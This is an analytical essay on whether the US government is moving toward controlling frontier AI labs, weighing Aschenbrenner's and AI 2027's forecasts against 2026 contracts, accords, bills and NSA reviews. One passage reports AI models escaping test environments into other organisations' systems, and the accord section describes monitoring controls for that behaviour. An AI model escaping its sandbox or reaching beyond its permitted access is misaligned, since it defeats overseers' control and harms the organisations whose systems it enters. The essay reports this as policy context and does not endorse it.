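Reviewers also tend to judge timing unevenly, treating an event that comes early as a striking success and one that has not come yet as still pending. By that standard, a prediction about 2027 can succeed at any time but cannot fail before 2028. A contract that arrives more than a year early is as much a timing error as one that arrives more than a year late.

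Some of the wording in AI 2027 would fit nearly any outcome. The scenario calls integration "slow" without giving a number, so both a seven-month delay and a three-year delay would qualify. AI 2027 also gives no size for the contract. The Pentagon's known commitments to OpenAI came to about $5.5 million by March 2026, which is enough to count as contracting directly. If AI 2027 had predicted $100 million in committed money by the end of 2026, the public figures would suggest it was wrong.

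A scenario can also influence the events it describes. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling an interviewer that he had read AI 2027. There is no sign that the scenario led to the Pentagon's agreements, and the Pentagon had already set up a unit in December 2024 to adopt frontier models.

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), a prediction market page, turned five of the scenario's claims into precise questions before the answers were known. In March 2026 traders gave a 70% chance that the leading company would take in $45 billion in revenue that year and a 9% chance that China would nationalise its AI research. Nobody had added a question about Pentagon contracts, so there is no record of how likely people thought such contracts were beforehand, which makes it harder to judge that prediction without hindsight.

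## Is the government taking over frontier AI, as some predicted?

By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier AI company. It bought the companies' models, reviewed some new ones before release and reportedly asked for a pause in one line of research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the government would have its own project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028. This could still happen. So far the evidence better fits a rival prediction, soft nationalisation, in which the state gains control step by step without buying the companies.

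### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner made the forecast in June 2024 in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of a book-length series of essays. He said his main aim was to describe what the government would do, not to recommend it. He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. By 2025 or 2026, AI beats people with doctorates at solving problems and earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
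2. A frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems, helps to convince scientists, executives and officials that superintelligence is close. By superintelligence he meant AI much smarter than humans.
3. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI.
4. The leading companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.
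5. By 2028 at the latest, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site to build general AI. Superintelligence follows by 2030.

His main reason was security. He thought no private company could keep its models from Chinese intelligence once China made stealing them a priority, because that would take constant vetting and monitoring of staff, as well as physical protection for data centres. He also thought it would be reckless to leave the most powerful weapon in the world to a chief executive. In his view, competing companies would be tempted to skip safety work, and ordinary regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week.

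Aschenbrenner thought the project would be "functionally a project of the national security state", but that it did not have to be literal nationalisation. He suggested that the companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and clumsily, then suddenly. His example was the Covid pandemic, when Congress went from near-indifference to spending more than 10% of national income within weeks. The original Manhattan Project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi first got $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began more than two years after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to the president. Aschenbrenner called a government project inevitable but was not confident it would be competent.

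Much of this depends on how soon general AI arrives. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's case that it was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is somewhat weaker now because AI has advanced very quickly since. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

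The politics have followed Aschenbrenner's account less closely. Something like the frightening demonstration he described arguably happened in 2026, when AI models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic alone reported four such cases (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump responded with a two-page voluntary agreement. Aschenbrenner could reply that the incidents did too little damage to change minds and that he always expected the government to be late. But they show that alarming AI behaviour does not automatically lead to a government project.

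### How the forecast has scored so far

A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, left his prediction of a government project open because national security agencies were becoming more involved, but no project existed and the deadline had not passed. Of the seven other main predictions it covered, it rated three on track, one wrong, two too early to grade and one open.

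That grade is still right. The forecast runs to the end of 2028, and nothing since mid-2026 amounts to a merger of the leading companies or a research team at a secure site. Counting the existing Pentagon contracts would be generous, even given the comparison with Boeing. Boeing builds bombers to the military's order and can sell its stealth fighters only to the government, whereas the Pentagon mostly buys versions of products that AI companies already sell to everyone.

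The prediction marked wrong also matters for the project. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. According to the scorecard, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the frontier. If rivals can get something nearly as good a few months later, moving American researchers to a guarded site would give the US only a brief advantage. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for the project but doesn't refute it, because he thought a lead of a few months could decide a war.

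### The commission's Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a similar idea its first recommendation. USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It listed two specific steps:

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay for them.
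- The defense secretary would give items in the AI supply chain the top "DX" priority rating.

Despite the Manhattan Project name, the commission's two steps would have made the government a very large customer, paying AI companies to go faster while leaving them private. The original Manhattan Project built its own laboratories and factories and kept the bomb in government hands. The commission's steps are closer to AI 2027, in which a fictional company receives a defence contract with the same DX rating, than to Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory.

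The goal was also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard long before the second, so Congress would not have known when the programme had succeeded.

Critics mainly disputed the premise that China was racing to build superintelligence. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence "threadbare". If China was not racing, a public American programme might have prompted it to start. Other critics thought an arms race was the least safe way to build such a technology.

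As far as is publicly known, Congress had not created the Manhattan Project-style AI programme by early December 2026. Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it connects the energy department's laboratories with companies that remain independent.

### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation, like Aschenbrenner's forecast, assumes that private American companies lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and that the US government will not accept falling behind. In both forecasts, the government will therefore want more control over the companies, but how it will get that control differs.

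Those who expect soft nationalisation think a full takeover would be impractical and probably unnecessary. By 2024 the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding. Google, Microsoft and Meta have tied AI closely to the rest of their businesses, so separating their AI laboratories would be a legal and financial ordeal. Officials also tend to believe that competition is what put the US ahead. And they can get most of what they want for security with weaker measures, adding more as their fears grow:

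- reporting duties, inspections and officials stationed inside companies
- security clearances for researchers, and limits on where they may travel or work
- government approval for large training runs, customers or new models
- seats on company boards and, in extreme cases, shares

For instance, if China built swarms of AI-controlled drones, the US government might require leading AI researchers to hold security clearances, restrict what they share abroad and appoint officials to company boards. It would then control much of the work, but shareholders would still own the companies.

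An expert interviewed for *What AI nationalization could really look like* makes a similar case for 2026. The government can already shape AI companies through procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House. These are all cheaper than buying a company, and the expert thinks they are "the much more likely pathway". One argument for public ownership is that it could share out gains that would otherwise go to a small group of investors.

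*The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, opposes every version of government control. It uses "soft" more narrowly, to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and argues that these rest on the same false premise as outright ownership, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. It warns that government control of important technologies has harmed competition in the past. But markets alone do not stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry.

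The prediction of soft nationalisation is also hard to disprove. Its list of measures begins with ordinary contracts and reporting rules, which governments apply to many industries that are not considered nationalised. Almost any government action short of buying the companies would therefore seem to confirm it.

### Four degrees of involvement

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It is more useful to ask what the government can make a company do. That gives four degrees of involvement, each with its own test:

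| Degree | Test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The government buys models, and a company that refuses its terms loses only the government's business | Met, but the government tried to punish Anthropic more widely |
| Regulator | The government can set safety rules or block a model, even if the developer sells it nothing | Met by some states and partly, in practice, by the federal government |
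| Director of research | The government decides what a company may study or who does the work, and the company cannot refuse | Not shown, though officials reportedly asked for a pause in one field |
| Owner | The government can appoint a company's leaders or owns its models | Not met |

A government does not have to go through these stages in order. It could own a small stake in a company without any say in its work, or stop a research project at a company it has never paid.

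The wider measures against Anthropic, which a California court blocked, went beyond what a dissatisfied customer can normally do. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have gone further by leaving the company no right to refuse, but he did not use it.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill on AI suppliers' security would mostly increase the government's power as a customer, because a developer could avoid the bill's reporting rules by not selling to the military.

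### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that, despite its name, the accord covers AI in general and not only the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

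1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

On paper this resembles how banks and listed companies check their accounts. But the accord creates no legal duty and names no penalty. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

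*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all the deadlines the White House added in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The audits have no completion deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything.

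The dates came out of a meeting with the government's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs. A company that argues with Michael over a contract may therefore face him again over safety. This gives the Pentagon more influence than its spending would suggest, even though the accord is voluntary.

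Before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied advocacy groups had argued that voluntary commitments were inadequate. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, they wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits. The accord later adopted outside audits but left the companies free to choose the auditor and to withdraw.

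### Reviews behind closed doors

The government may already have more power over new models than the accord suggests. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models, and leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including the thresholds for which models it covers. Smaller developers in particular complained about this.

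The reviews are nominally voluntary but seem to have consequences. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or say what happened when a company disagreed.

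Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) give a similar account in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a Senate bill requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If both accounts are right, the federal government already does part of a regulator's job, but without published rules or a clear way to appeal. Companies may go along because they agree with the reviewers or because they fear the consequences of refusing, and outsiders cannot tell which.

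California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws apply whether or not a company has a government contract, so the three states meet the test for a regulator more clearly than any federal body does.

### The bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

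| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representative Don Beyer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

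The evaluators would give the government its own people watching a model develop. It now learns about unreleased models mostly from the company or from tests the company has agreed to. Evaluators on site could see results the company would prefer to leave out of a report, though they might also come to share the company's views, as inspectors in other industries sometimes do.

The power to limit how fast capabilities grow would go further, because it could stop a company from training a model at all. That comes close to directing the company's research, whereas a regulator normally decides whether a finished product is safe to sell. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican backs the draft.

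Some members of both parties want some kind of AI law. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the president prefers self-policing, which makes a binding law less likely in the short term.

### The cryptography request

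The best evidence that the government has tried to direct research concerns code-breaking. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

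On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

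The companies' joint statement of 5 December does not mention a request or announce a pause. They said they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which sounds like a reason to refuse a pause.

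By the companies' own account, the government therefore had a say in what they published. It is much less certain that the government changed what they studied. Even if officials did ask for a pause, that would count as directing research only if a company could not safely refuse, and no report describes a legal order or a threat. If all the companies had stopped work against their own judgment, that would be strong evidence of government control over research.

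The early history of the atomic bomb also involved secrecy of this kind. Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep nuclear research secret and was ridiculed. In 2026 the companies accepted some secrecy within months while remaining private businesses. This would be expected under soft nationalisation, although companies that find a dangerous security flaw often keep the details quiet without any government involvement.

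### Who owns the models?

The companies still own their models, and the accord gives the government no shares or board seats. Its board committees are meant to be independent, and they report to the companies' own boards. No federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known.

The Pentagon came closest to ownership when it requested government-owned computing centres, which Congress seemed unlikely to fund in full. Even with the centres, the Pentagon would still rent or license the models that run on them. It would need its own researchers and models to do without the AI companies.

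### Does buying lead to control?

Military contracts give the government some control, mostly over how the military may use a model. The Pentagon made "any lawful use" a condition of its main AI deals, and the companies brief it on models they have not yet released. The September ruling in Washington upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier whose restrictions it considers a risk. The contracts pay for prototypes, but their public parts do not let the Pentagon decide what a company's next general model will be able to do.

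Defence contracts make up too little of the AI companies' income to give the government control of them. A supplier that earns nearly all its income elsewhere can walk away, as Anthropic did. Lockheed Martin could not easily do the same because it depends on government orders, so Aschenbrenner's comparison with a traditional defence contractor does not yet fit.

Buying AI has also made the government more dependent on the companies, as shown by the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude and the health department's decision to keep it. Having several suppliers reduces that dependence, but not if they all raise their prices or all refuse the same use.

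The cryptography case shows that the government also depends on the companies for information. It learned about these weaknesses because the companies reported them. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models thoroughly. If the companies had said nothing, officials might have found out much later, perhaps from an attack.

In that case, the government seems to have become involved in the companies' research more because of fear of a shared danger than through procurement. Contracts do not explain its influence, since Anthropic was cooperating on one of the most sensitive subjects in national security while still under the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

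Aschenbrenner expected fear to have this effect, and on that point his account holds up better than a theory based on military spending. He also expected officials to conclude that private companies could not be trusted with the technology, but in 2026 officials still relied on those companies to find the dangers, report them and hire their own auditors.
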